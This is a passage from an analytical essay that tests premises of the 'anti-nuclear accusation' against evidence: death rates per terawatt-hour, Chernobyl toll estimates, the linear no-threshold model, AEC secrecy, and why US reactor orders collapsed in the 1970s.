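Nobody can yet count the deaths that advanced AI will cause or prevent. Nuclear power is easier to judge, because plants have supplied electricity since 1954 and researchers have studied the accidents closely. Their findings bear on three premises of the anti-nuclear accusation: that nuclear power was safer than its alternatives (N1), that its opponents exaggerated the danger (N2), and that the loss from its decline exceeded the harm it prevented (N4).

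### Deaths per unit of electricity

Fossil fuels generate most of the world's electricity, so they would kill more people than nuclear power even if the two were equally dangerous. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* therefore compares deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
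| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

These rates come from different methods. For fossil fuels, Our World in Data (2026) uses a 2007 study by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, who modelled deaths from air pollution in Europe. For wind and solar it uses a database of accidents. Most of the hydropower deaths come from the 1975 collapse of China's Banqiao dam.

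For nuclear power, Our World in Data divides the deaths from Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) by all the electricity that nuclear plants have generated, about 97,000 terawatt-hours by 2021:

(433 + 2,314) / 97,000 ≈ 0.03

The figure of 433 deaths at Chernobyl includes about 50 workers and firefighters plus a high estimate of deaths from thyroid cancer. It excludes deaths from other cancers that small doses of radiation may have caused across Europe, and estimates of those vary widely. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of the three worst-affected countries, expected up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) predicted 16,000 across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a 2006 report for a Green member of the European Parliament, predicted 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide.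 Greenpeace estimated 93,000 that year.

Putting each estimate into the same formula gives a different death rate for nuclear power:

| Estimate | Deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data | 433 | 0.03 |
| Chernobyl Forum | 4,000 | 0.07 |
| Cardis and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.19 |
| Fairlie and Sumner | 30,000–60,000 | 0.33–0.64 |
| Greenpeace | 93,000 | 0.98 |

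Even with Greenpeace's figure, nuclear power would be about a third as deadly as gas and a twenty-fifth as deadly as coal. For nuclear power to be as deadly as coal, Chernobyl would have had to kill about 2.4 million people.

The dispute over Fukushima's death toll is mostly about which deaths to count. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. Nearly all of the other 2,313 deaths were caused by the evacuation, and many of the people who died were elderly. Someone who thinks the authorities moved too many people could blame those deaths on fear of radiation instead of on the reactors. Our World in Data attributes them to nuclear power, which seems fair because nobody would have had to leave without the accident.

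N1 is therefore true if the alternative is a fossil fuel, and for most of the nuclear plants that utilities considered in the 1970s, the alternative was coal. A 2010 National Research Council study, cited in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, found that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. Nuclear power, wind and solar are too close in safety to rank with confidence, but any of the higher estimates of Chernobyl's death toll would make nuclear power the most dangerous of the three.

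### The linear no-threshold model

Most of the deaths in the higher Chernobyl estimates come from a formula, and no doctor could say which patients they were. According to the linear no-threshold model, every dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to the dose, and no dose is entirely safe. In its simplest form,

expected deaths = 0.05 × average dose in sieverts × number of people

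The 0.05 is a rounded figure from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts.

If a million people each received an extra millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) of radiation, which is less than most people get from natural sources in a year, the model would predict 50 extra deaths. But about 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers anyway, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*. That is 200,000 deaths in a population of a million, and chance alone would typically move the total by about 400, so nobody could detect the extra 50 by counting deaths.

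The evidence is much better at higher doses. Among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, the risk of solid cancer rises in proportion to dose, and researchers can detect this pattern down to about 100 millisieverts. Below that they extrapolate, and most of the predicted deaths far from Chernobyl depend on their assumption that such low doses are harmful. If the extrapolation is right, thousands of people have died or will die of cancers that no one can trace to the accident.

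In 1979, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that nearby residents received an average of 0.017 millisieverts, less than two days of natural background radiation. Under the linear model, that gave each of them about a one in 1.2 million chance of a fatal cancer. The Nobel laureate Rosalyn Yalow complained at the time that researchers were wasting money looking for physical harm they would never be able to demonstrate, a view consistent even with the linear model.

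Researchers also estimate deaths from coal smoke statistically, by applying a small added risk to a large population, as Cardis and colleagues did with radiation. The coal figures are firmer because researchers have measured the effects of air pollution at the levels people breathe. Still, anyone who dismisses the predicted cancers from Chernobyl as theoretical should be equally careful with the deaths attributed to coal.

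Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers, defend the linear model in a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute about plans to power AI with nuclear energy. They respond to three criticisms: that the evidence of harm below 100 millisieverts is weak, that ideology shaped an influential 1956 report in favour of the model, and that cells can repair the damage from small doses. They reply that international scientific bodies have weighed the evidence for decades and still recommend the model. Rival theories, in which small doses are harmless or even beneficial, lack good data from humans. Guerra and Khlaaf also accuse critics of cherry-picking, since some researchers think low doses are more dangerous than the model implies.

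This is a good defence of using the model to set safety rules, where some excess caution may be acceptable, but a weaker defence of using it to estimate a death toll, which has to be accurate.

### What US regulators now think

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model and the rule known as ALARA, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already within legal limits. His order said that both "lack sound scientific basis" (Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*).

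In July 2026 the commission responded with a proposed rule that keeps the linear model and the existing dose limits but drops ALARA. It found no alternative model ready for use. It also cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that if a safe threshold exists, it is no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of what a nuclear worker may legally receive in a year. The commission's support for the model is more persuasive because it was under pressure to reject it, since Trump wants to quadruple nuclear energy production, partly to supply AI data centres.

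The proposal's case against ALARA is about cost: operators have often kept reducing tiny doses "without a reasonable stopping point". It gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable price for avoiding radiation. A person-rem is a dose of 10 millisieverts to one person. Under the linear model, that price comes to roughly $10 million for each death avoided. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the amounts companies set for themselves are generally well above its own benchmark. If so, some of the money spent on reducing doses would save more lives elsewhere.

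The commission had taken a different view in 2021, when it rejected three petitions against the linear model. In a Nuclear Regulatory Commission voting record, one commissioner wrote that it should not drop ALARA "without convincing scientific evidence that low doses of radiation are not harmful". The science has changed little since. Zhang reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the nuclear industry, said there is no technical basis for the change. Some supporters of nuclear power also have doubts. The nuclear engineer Katy Huff argues that looser limits without new research will not speed up construction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations*. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that it is not lowering the bar on safety (Fortune, 2026). The final rules were due in November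 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics.

### What the Atomic Energy Commission kept quiet

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. In 1957 it published a study in which scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. By 1964 companies were planning much larger reactors, and the AEC asked Brookhaven for an update. The scientists' new worst case was up to 45,000 deaths, with damage over an area that could be the size of Pennsylvania.

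The AEC told Congress in general terms that an accident could be worse than the 1957 study had suggested, but it did not publish the new figures. It released the papers only in 1973, after critics demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act.

The scientists had assumed that almost everything went wrong at once, and they could not say how likely that was. Officials reasonably feared that the public would mistake a remote possibility for a forecast, but they could have published the study and explained its assumptions. The government wanted people to accept nuclear power, and it reported selectively by releasing the less alarming study and withholding the more alarming one.

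The second dispute was about emergency cooling. Reactor fuel stays dangerously hot after a shutdown, so if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to flood the core before it melts. Around 1970 engineers in Idaho tested this on a small model without nuclear fuel. Steam pressure forced most of the emergency water out through the break before it reached the core.

The AEC issued interim safety rules in 1971 and held hearings on them in 1972 and 1973. Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist, questioned its witnesses on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Several of the AEC's own experts turned out to doubt the calculations behind the rules. At the end of 1973 the agency tightened the rules, lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

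Starting in 1978, engineers in Idaho tested a small working reactor and found that the fuel stayed cooler than the official formulas predicted. Kendall and Ford had been right that the AEC had not shown that emergency cooling would work, but the tests gave little support to the fear that it would fail. In the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the equipment could have protected the core, but operators with poor information and training shut off most of the water. The hearings had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid much less attention to human error.

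Congress abolished the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which From the New World blames on "nuclear Doomers". It did so partly because the public no longer trusted the agency to judge the safety of reactors it also had a duty to promote.

### Which of the opponents' claims held up

Opponents were right that official estimates of accident risk were too low, or at least too confident. In 1975 the government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies about one meltdown. At least five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is a little unfair, because the study covered American designs and Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet type with serious design flaws. Also, a single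 tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. However, Guerra and Khlaaf point out that the study also overlooked some causes of accidents, such as earthquakes.

Opponents also warned that an accident could ruin a whole region, and the Chernobyl accident did. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that the emergency response and clean-up involved more than 500,000 people and cost an estimated $68 billion. In 1991 Belarus spent 22% of its national budget on the consequences. Some British sheep farmers, more than a thousand miles away, faced restrictions until 2012. The number of deaths per terawatt-hour doesn't measure any of these effects. Soviet officials waited 36 hours before telling local residents about the accident, which was a worse concealment than anything the AEC did.

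In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, warned that radiation could cause 16,000 extra cancer deaths a year in the United States, and they later doubled the figure. They assumed that every American would receive the maximum dose the government allowed, 1.7 millisieverts a year, but nuclear plants exposed the public to far less. Their forecast was grossly exaggerated, though it had merit as a criticism of the legal limit, which a National Academy of Sciences committee called unnecessarily high in 1972. By then the AEC had proposed much stricter standards for emissions from power plants.

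Other claims were wrong. The physicist Ernest Sternglass blamed fallout from weapons tests for about 400,000 infant deaths in the United States, and later said that Three Mile Island had killed hundreds of babies. Other scientists examined his statistics and rejected them. The popular fear that a power reactor could explode like an atomic bomb was also wrong, because reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235.

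Opponents of nuclear power were right that governments would struggle to find a permanent place for the waste. The United States still has no permanent site for spent fuel from its power plants. But the stored fuel has not caused the disaster that many opponents expected.

N2 is true of Sternglass and mostly false of Kendall and Ford. Andreessen and Ng group all opponents of nuclear power together, which hides the difference between people who invented a danger and people who found one that officials had played down.

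### Estimates of what the decline cost

The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have generated the same electricity, and multiplied the amount of electricity by the deaths each fuel causes per terawatt-hour. They estimated that nuclear power itself caused about 4,900 deaths in the same period.

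Their figure is for the lives that nuclear power saved, not the cost of its decline. It also depends largely on the same 2007 study as the coal rate in the table above, so it does not independently confirm that rate.

After Fukushima, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity within months. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants and a machine learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the closures cost society 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated about 1,100 such deaths a year.

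This is the best evidence for N4, because the reactors already existed and the study covers only a few years. But it is evidence against closing working reactors early. Germany had already paid to build them, so the result does not show that a country would gain by building new ones.

Makarin, Qian and Wang made the largest estimate, in a preliminary paper mainly about lobbying by fossil fuel interests. They compared the growth of nuclear power before and after Chernobyl and concluded that the world had lost 0.301 plants per country per year. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to

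0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 plants

They then used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to measure how air pollution changed in the nearest city when a nuclear plant opened. It fell by more than 15%, which they estimated would add about 816,000 life years per plant. Multiplying that by 389 plants gives their total of about 318 million life years lost worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

Makarin and colleagues say this figure "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin 15 years after Chernobyl, and a new plant may have replaced more or less fossil fuel in 1990 than it did later. They assume the missing plants would have been built in places at least as populous as the existing ones. They also assign the same benefit to every missing plant, whether it would have opened in 1987 or last year.

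A rougher calculation gives another reason to be cautious about the figure of 318 million life years. A one-gigawatt reactor generates about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal with it would prevent about 170 deaths a year at the European rate. If 389 such reactors had opened steadily over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years and prevented about 1.3 million deaths. If each death from air pollution shortens a life by 10 to 20 years, 318 million life years is equivalent to 16 to 32 million deaths. Some nuclear plants have several reactors, and some countries have dirtier coal plants than Europe does, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

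Poberejsky and Gex blame Three Mile Island instead. They built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries whose nuclear growth resembled America's before 1979. They estimated that without the accident, the United States would have about 200 more reactors and 2.3 million fewer people would have died early from air pollution.

Their result also depends heavily on the assumption, extrapolated from patents, that reactors would have become about three times as powerful, enough for nuclear power to supply 94% of US electricity. The biggest reactors had reached nearly 1.5 gigawatts by the late 1970s, and no country has built a 2-gigawatt reactor since, including France, which kept building after Three Mile Island. With reactors of ordinary size, nuclear power would have saved far fewer lives. Poberejsky and Gex also attribute some unbuilt American plants to one accident that Makarin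 and colleagues attribute to another, so adding their totals would count those plants twice.

Ng's claim that fear of nuclear power led to millions of early deaths is therefore possible but unproven. The rough calculation gives a little over one million deaths, and only if every unbuilt plant would have replaced coal and was not built because of fear.

### What the estimates leave out

More reactors would probably have meant more accidents. Makarin and colleagues could not calculate the harm from these because meltdowns are so rare, but past accidents can be used to make a rough guess. Two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have released very large amounts of radiation in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, another 7,400 reactor-years would lead to about 0.7 more such accidents. If each killed 16,000 people, as Cardis and colleagues predicted for Chernobyl, the expected toll would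 be about 12,000. That is a hundredth of the deaths the reactors might have prevented, although this comparison leaves out the evacuations and the ruined land.

The true figure might be lower still, because new reactors are safer than old ones. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept ageing reactors running after Chernobyl, and that older reactors have more accidents. Stopping new plants may therefore have brought back some of the danger that opponents hoped to avoid.

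The risk from nuclear weapons is much harder to count. Civilian nuclear programmes spread knowledge and materials that can help a country build a bomb. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If more reactors had added one percentage point to the chance of a war that killed 100 million people, the expected toll would have been a million deaths, almost as many as the missing plants might have prevented. Nobody knows whether the effect would have been that large. It would probably have been smaller for plants in the United States and Britain, which already had nuclear weapons.

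The nuclear industry also achieved its safety record under strict government regulation. After Three Mile Island, American regulators demanded better control rooms and training, and after Chernobyl, engineers modified the other reactors of the same design. The rate of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour is therefore not evidence of how safe nuclear power would have been without those rules. Some of the rules exist because of opponents like Kendall and Ford, who deserve a little of the credit for the safety statistics that people now quote against the anti-nuclear movement. Other rules may have added cost with almost no benefit, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now says ALARA did in practice.

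Most activists of the 1970s also could not weigh climate change as people do now. Exxon's managers first heard about global warming from James Black in 1977, and the IPCC did not report a human influence on the climate until 1995. One exception was Amory Lovins, a leading critic of nuclear power, who warned in 1976 that long-term reliance on coal would double the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He wanted efficiency and renewable energy instead, with fossil fuels used during the transition.

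Activists had less excuse for ignoring coal smoke, since the London smog of 1952 had killed thousands of people. But the best-known evidence that ordinary levels of fine particles shorten lives came from a study of six American cities that was not published until 1993. The German government had all this evidence when it closed its reactors in 2011.

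## What stopped the building of nuclear plants

American utilities ordered 41 nuclear reactors in 1973, only two in 1978, and then none for almost thirty years. Premise N3 is that anti-nuclear campaigners caused this decline. Andreessen and Ng mostly take the premise for granted, though Ng also blames oil companies for creating fear of nuclear power.

### Orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

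The nuclear industry's decline began about five years before the Three Mile Island accident of 28 March 1979, though many people date it to the accident. The table below combines figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) with other events of those years. The fourth column shows the range of the industry's regional forecasts, made each year, for annual growth in peak electricity demand.

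| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Forecast growth in demand | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 | | Court requires environmental reviews of plants (1971) |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 7.7–9.9% | Hearings on emergency cooling begin |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 | 6.3–10.0% | Arab oil embargo; stricter cooling rules |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | 5.5–8.7% | Congress abolishes the Atomic Energy Commission |
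| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 4.6–8.3% | Fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 4.9–7.3% | California restricts new plants |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 3.2–6.3% | Mass arrests at Seabrook, New Hampshire |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | 3.3–6.0% | Congress opens power generation to new companies |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 | 1.9–5.6% | Three Mile Island; second oil shock |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 | 1.5–4.4% | Interest rates reach about 20% |
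| 1981 | 0 | 6 | 1.8–4.2% | Interest rates still near their peak |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | | |

Utilities had cancelled 52 reactors by the end of 1978, and they cancelled another 48 in the next four years. Hultman and Koomey (2013) put the share of cancellations before the Three Mile Island accident at 40%, lower than these counts imply, because they also included cancellations after 1982. Their earlier *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* pointed out that utilities eventually cancelled all 41 reactors they had ordered after 1973. All of those orders were placed before the accident.

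The best-known protests also came after most of the fall in orders. When police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the Seabrook site in May 1977, annual orders had already fallen by 90% from their peak. Opponents had fought plants in courts and hearings before that. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*, which blames activists for much of the industry's trouble, says they challenged 73% of the licence applications filed between 1970 and 1972. Utilities still placed 79 orders in 1972 and 1973, so the challenges did not deter them at the time. The challenges could still have made the plants slower and more expensive to build.

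### Slower demand and expensive money

From about 1960 until the early 1970s, US electricity use grew about 7% a year, and utilities ordered enough plants for demand to keep doubling every ten years. After the oil shocks, growth fell to about 3% a year, which raises demand by only a third in ten years. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires. According to Koomey and Hultman, this margin was 27% in 1974, 35% in 1975, and between 30% and 41% in every year until 1984.

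In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects. A government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* attributed the postponements to worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand.

The Energy Information Administration examined the reasons for all 100 cancellations, using state commission rulings for the most expensive ones and asking the utilities about the rest. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of the cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, changing or uncertain regulation to 37, and the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage to 18. State authorities refused permission for six. Most cancellations had more than one cause, and regulation was never the only cause. In its notes, the agency mentions local opposition, environmental or consumer groups, or California's 1976 law in only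 eight cases.

The utilities that gave these explanations had a reason to blame something outside their control, because they wanted to charge their customers for the abandoned plants. But they could have blamed protesters just as easily as a bad forecast. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, is a useful check because it had no difficulty raising capital. It still could not justify finishing at least four reactors, because lower forecasts had pushed the need for them too far into the future.

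Slower demand does not explain why nuclear plants suffered so much more than others. Between 1972 and 1982 utilities cancelled about 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity but only 23,000 megawatts of plants that burn fossil fuels. A nuclear plant costs more to build and takes longer, so its owner pays more interest before it earns anything. If a utility spends money at a steady rate over *T* years and borrows at an annual interest rate *r*, its bill at completion is the construction cost multiplied by

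((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1) / (*T* × ln(1 + *r*))

Borrowing at 6% interest over six years of construction adds 20% to the cost of a plant. Doubling the construction time raises that to 45%, doubling the interest rate raises it to 43%, and doubling both raises it to 113%. Inflation offset part of this burden in the 1970s, because utilities repaid their loans in cheaper dollars. The blame can't be divided neatly between delay and high interest rates, because nearly half of the increase from 20% to 113% occurs only when the two are combined. A lawsuit that delayed a plant by two years therefore added far more to its cost in 1980 than it would have in 1965.

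### How much cost came from safety rules

Opponents caused some delay. In a 1971 case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a citizens' group won a court ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission had to examine the environmental effects of each plant it licensed. The ruling slowed licensing for more than a year. The Diablo Canyon plant in California, which also faced protests, lawsuits and interventions by state agencies, opened about ten years late.

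Some of that delay was justified. Diablo Canyon's opponents said the plant might not withstand an earthquake. According to Koomey and Hultman, it emerged in 1981 that the builders had reversed some of the pipes, which had almost disabled the reactors' earthquake protection.

*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) provides the best statistical evidence that opposition raised costs. It compares American plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s and finds that nuclear plants cost more in states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. The coal comparison helps rule out causes such as high wages or a slow bureaucracy, which should make both kinds of plant more expensive. But Benson did not measure local opposition directly, and nuclear plants may be more sensitive than coal plants to other things that make a state a difficult place to build.

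Researchers who study construction costs disagree about whether nuclear power has to become more expensive. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They used overnight costs, which leave out interest. These costs roughly tripled for American plants begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. They rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell in South Korea. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nothing inherent in the technology makes costs rise.

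Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler published a harsh reply in 2017. They accused Lovering and colleagues of cherry-picking data, including misleading figures from early experimental reactors, and hiding the real cost of nuclear power. Their objection to overnight costs is sound, because those costs exclude interest, so a plant that stands half-finished for five years can look cheap. The early reactors matter less, since costs rose steeply after them too. Both sides agree that American costs were climbing fast before 1979.

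Neither the original study nor the reply separates safety rules from other causes. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to do this in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020) by breaking American plants down by component. They found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers, rather than standard reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations accounted for only part of the increase. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

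Rules can also raise soft costs, so regulation was not necessarily a minor cause. If an inspector rejects a wall, the company pays to build it, tear it down and build it again, and most of this cost appears in the accounts as labour. Poor planning has the same effect. Koomey and Hultman report that builders started many reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished. The Washington Public Power Supply System's attempt to build five plants at once, on three sites and with three reactor designs, ended in one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history.

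Cost overruns have also continued since the mass protests ended. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) reports that in recent decades, projects in the United States, France, Finland and Britain have often cost more than twice the original estimate. It treats the regulator as only one of five parties that may contribute to overruns, along with subcontractors, equipment suppliers, design and management teams, and creditors.

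### France, South Korea and China

France built quickly, reaching 43 reactors by 1985, despite large protests, including one at the Creys-Malville site in 1977 in which a demonstrator died. One state-owned utility bought standard designs from one supplier, whereas in the United States four suppliers sold reactors that about 20 engineering firms then customized for different utilities. France also had little fossil fuel of its own. French costs still rose, even though France had no accident like Three Mile Island.

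South Korea placed its nuclear office directly under the president and gave one company a monopoly. After political reforms gave local politicians more power, those in Yonggwang used it to slow construction, and the county cancelled building permits for new reactors. This is good evidence that local opposition can delay a plant when the political system allows it. Recent Chinese reactors have taken four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each, according to Makarin and colleagues.

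South Korea and China also had fast-growing demand, government finance and repeated designs, so their speed does not show how much protest slowed construction in the United States. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022), a later paper by Benson, uses detailed technical data on reactors around the world to try to separate these influences. Construction took longer where regional and local governments had more power. An increase of one standard deviation in decentralization was associated with about eight extra months for a typical large reactor. But the link disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. Either the designs explained the difference, or too few countries had built the same model for the test to detect an effect.

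Changes in electricity markets are another possible explanation. Under the old American system, a utility could usually recover its construction costs from its customers. In 1978, Congress passed a law that let independent companies compete to supply power, and their investors had to bear the risk of cost overruns. The law came too late to explain the collapse in orders in 1974 and 1975, but it helps explain why orders never recovered. Between 1979 and 1995, generation by companies other than utilities rose from 71 billion to almost 400 billion kilowatt-hours a year. In Britain, the government approved a new reactor at Sizewell in 1987, a year after Chernobyl. It gave up plans for more in 1989, when preparations to privatize the electricity industry exposed how much nuclear power cost.

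### Three Mile Island or Chernobyl?

Poberejsky and Gex acknowledge that the industry was in trouble before 1979 but argue that Three Mile Island did far more harm. Federal regulators had issued about 11 construction permits a year, with a peak of 23 in 1974, but they issued none between the accident and 2012. Utilities cancelled 42 of the 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident. Poberejsky and Gex also count 32 reactors that utilities abandoned during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.

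The last comparison is the strongest, because a company gives up much more when it abandons a half-built plant than when it drops a plan. The accident also led regulators to stop issuing operating licences for ten months and to demand new emergency plans. But interest rates peaked in the same years, and utilities already had far too much capacity. The permits are weaker evidence because utilities had ordered only 13 reactors in the four years before the accident, so regulators would soon have had few applications to approve anyway.

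Makarin and colleagues emphasize Chernobyl. The number of working reactors in the United States kept rising after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and levelled off after Chernobyl in 1986. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *The Unseen Fallout* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), took this to mean that Three Mile Island had "very little effect on construction" and that Chernobyl ended it.

This confuses opening a plant with deciding to build one. Most of the reactors that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered before 1974, and no American utility had ordered one in the eight years before Chernobyl. Chernobyl may have helped prevent a revival and probably mattered more in Europe, but it cannot have caused a fall in American orders that began twelve years earlier. Makarin and colleagues' estimate of the plants and life years lost worldwide has the same problem, because it projects forward the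 pre-1986 growth in working reactors.

Accidents may also matter less worldwide than either pair of dates suggests. Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell studied when 79 countries connected their first large reactor to the grid in *Failing the formative phase* (2021). Growth in demand, the size of the economy, dependence on imported energy and ties to a supplier country explained the pattern better than accidents did. The study covers countries starting a nuclear programme, so it can't settle why the United States stopped expanding its own.

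N3 blames campaigners, but they caused neither accident, whichever one did more damage. If an accident turned the public against nuclear power, the industry lost support mainly through its own failure, although campaigners may have made people more afraid than the radiation justified.

### What fossil fuel interests did after Chernobyl

Makarin and colleagues tested whether coal and oil interests used Chernobyl against their competitor. They first matched campaign donations from fossil fuel companies with 37,203 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. They compared each member with himself or herself over time, and allowed for differences between bills and election cycles:

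vote = α × donations + β × (donations × after Chernobyl) + member, bill and cycle effects

β measures how the link between donations and votes changed after Chernobyl. Members who received more fossil fuel money were less likely to cast anti-nuclear votes before the accident and more likely to afterwards. The shift was concentrated in close votes and in bills that directly affected nuclear investment.

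Comparing each member with themselves over time rules out that companies just gave to people who had always opposed nuclear power, but companies may still have given more to members who were turning against it. A member might also have moved closer to the coal industry for local reasons and received donations as a result. Fossil fuel companies also lobby about taxes and drilling, so a donation may have had nothing to do with reactors.

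Makarin and colleagues then asked whether the companies gave more after the accident. They report that the companies gave about 40% more in the 1986 election cycle, relative to firms outside the energy industry, but the estimate is imprecise. In about four out of five cases a company gave nothing, which makes the percentage hard to interpret. The share of fossil fuel companies that gave anything rose by about four percentage points relative to other firms. Among companies that did give, the amounts did not clearly increase in that cycle. Oil prices had also crashed in early 1986, before Chernobyl, which gave oil companies another reason to seek support in Congress.

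For the third test, they collected the three most widely read daily newspapers in each state, from six months before Chernobyl to a few months after it, and used ChatGPT to identify advertisements and classify articles. Fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident, but newspapers that already relied more on fossil fuel advertising increased their anti-nuclear coverage more. Twice the reliance was associated with roughly a fifth more anti-nuclear articles. Editors may have wanted to please advertisers. They may also have been writing for readers in coal and oil regions, whose jobs depended on those industries.

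The British test is the most convincing. Mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, so Makarin and colleagues could identify the members with ties to coal. After Chernobyl, these members each gave about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months, compared with other members. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and members sponsored by mining unions did not start talking more about health in general. The difference appeared only in 1987, around the general election, which suggests that politics drove it more than immediate alarm did. But Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so it is unclear whether the speeches stopped any plant. The unions were also defending miners' jobs, which differs from an oil company spreading fear.

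An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), reported that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Lobbying could explain this, but so could the lower need for reactors in countries with plenty of cheap coal.

Together, the tests make it likely that fossil fuel interests exploited Chernobyl, but they do not support Ng's claim that oil companies worked for years to create the fear. The evidence from Congress before Chernobyl weighs against that claim, since fossil fuel donations were then associated with fewer anti-nuclear votes.

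### The oil executive and Friends of the Earth

People who say the oil industry created the anti-nuclear movement usually mention Robert O. Anderson, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield. On Atomic Insights, the pro-nuclear blogger Rod Adams called Anderson's $200,000 gift to Friends of the Earth founder David Brower a "smoking gun". Makarin and colleagues repeat the story as an example of the industry's "fingerprints" on environmental groups.

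Both accounts trace back to F. William Engdahl's *A Century of War*, which came out more than twenty years after the gift. Adams (2013), in *Robert O. Anderson*, says he learned of the gift from that book, and Makarin and colleagues cite Engdahl too. Donald Gibson's *Environmentalism* (2003), which Adams quotes, says that Anderson provided "seed money" for the group, so he probably gave something. But neither Adams nor Makarin and colleagues cite a letter, grant record or account from the time that confirms the amount or purpose.

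The amount of the founding donation to Friends of the Earth is in doubt. *Friends of the Earth Workshop* puts it at $500,000 in 2019 dollars, or about $70,000 in 1969 dollars. Adams dates the gift to 1969 in one passage and 1970 in another. The group incorporated in July 1969, according to the Bancroft Library, which holds its records.

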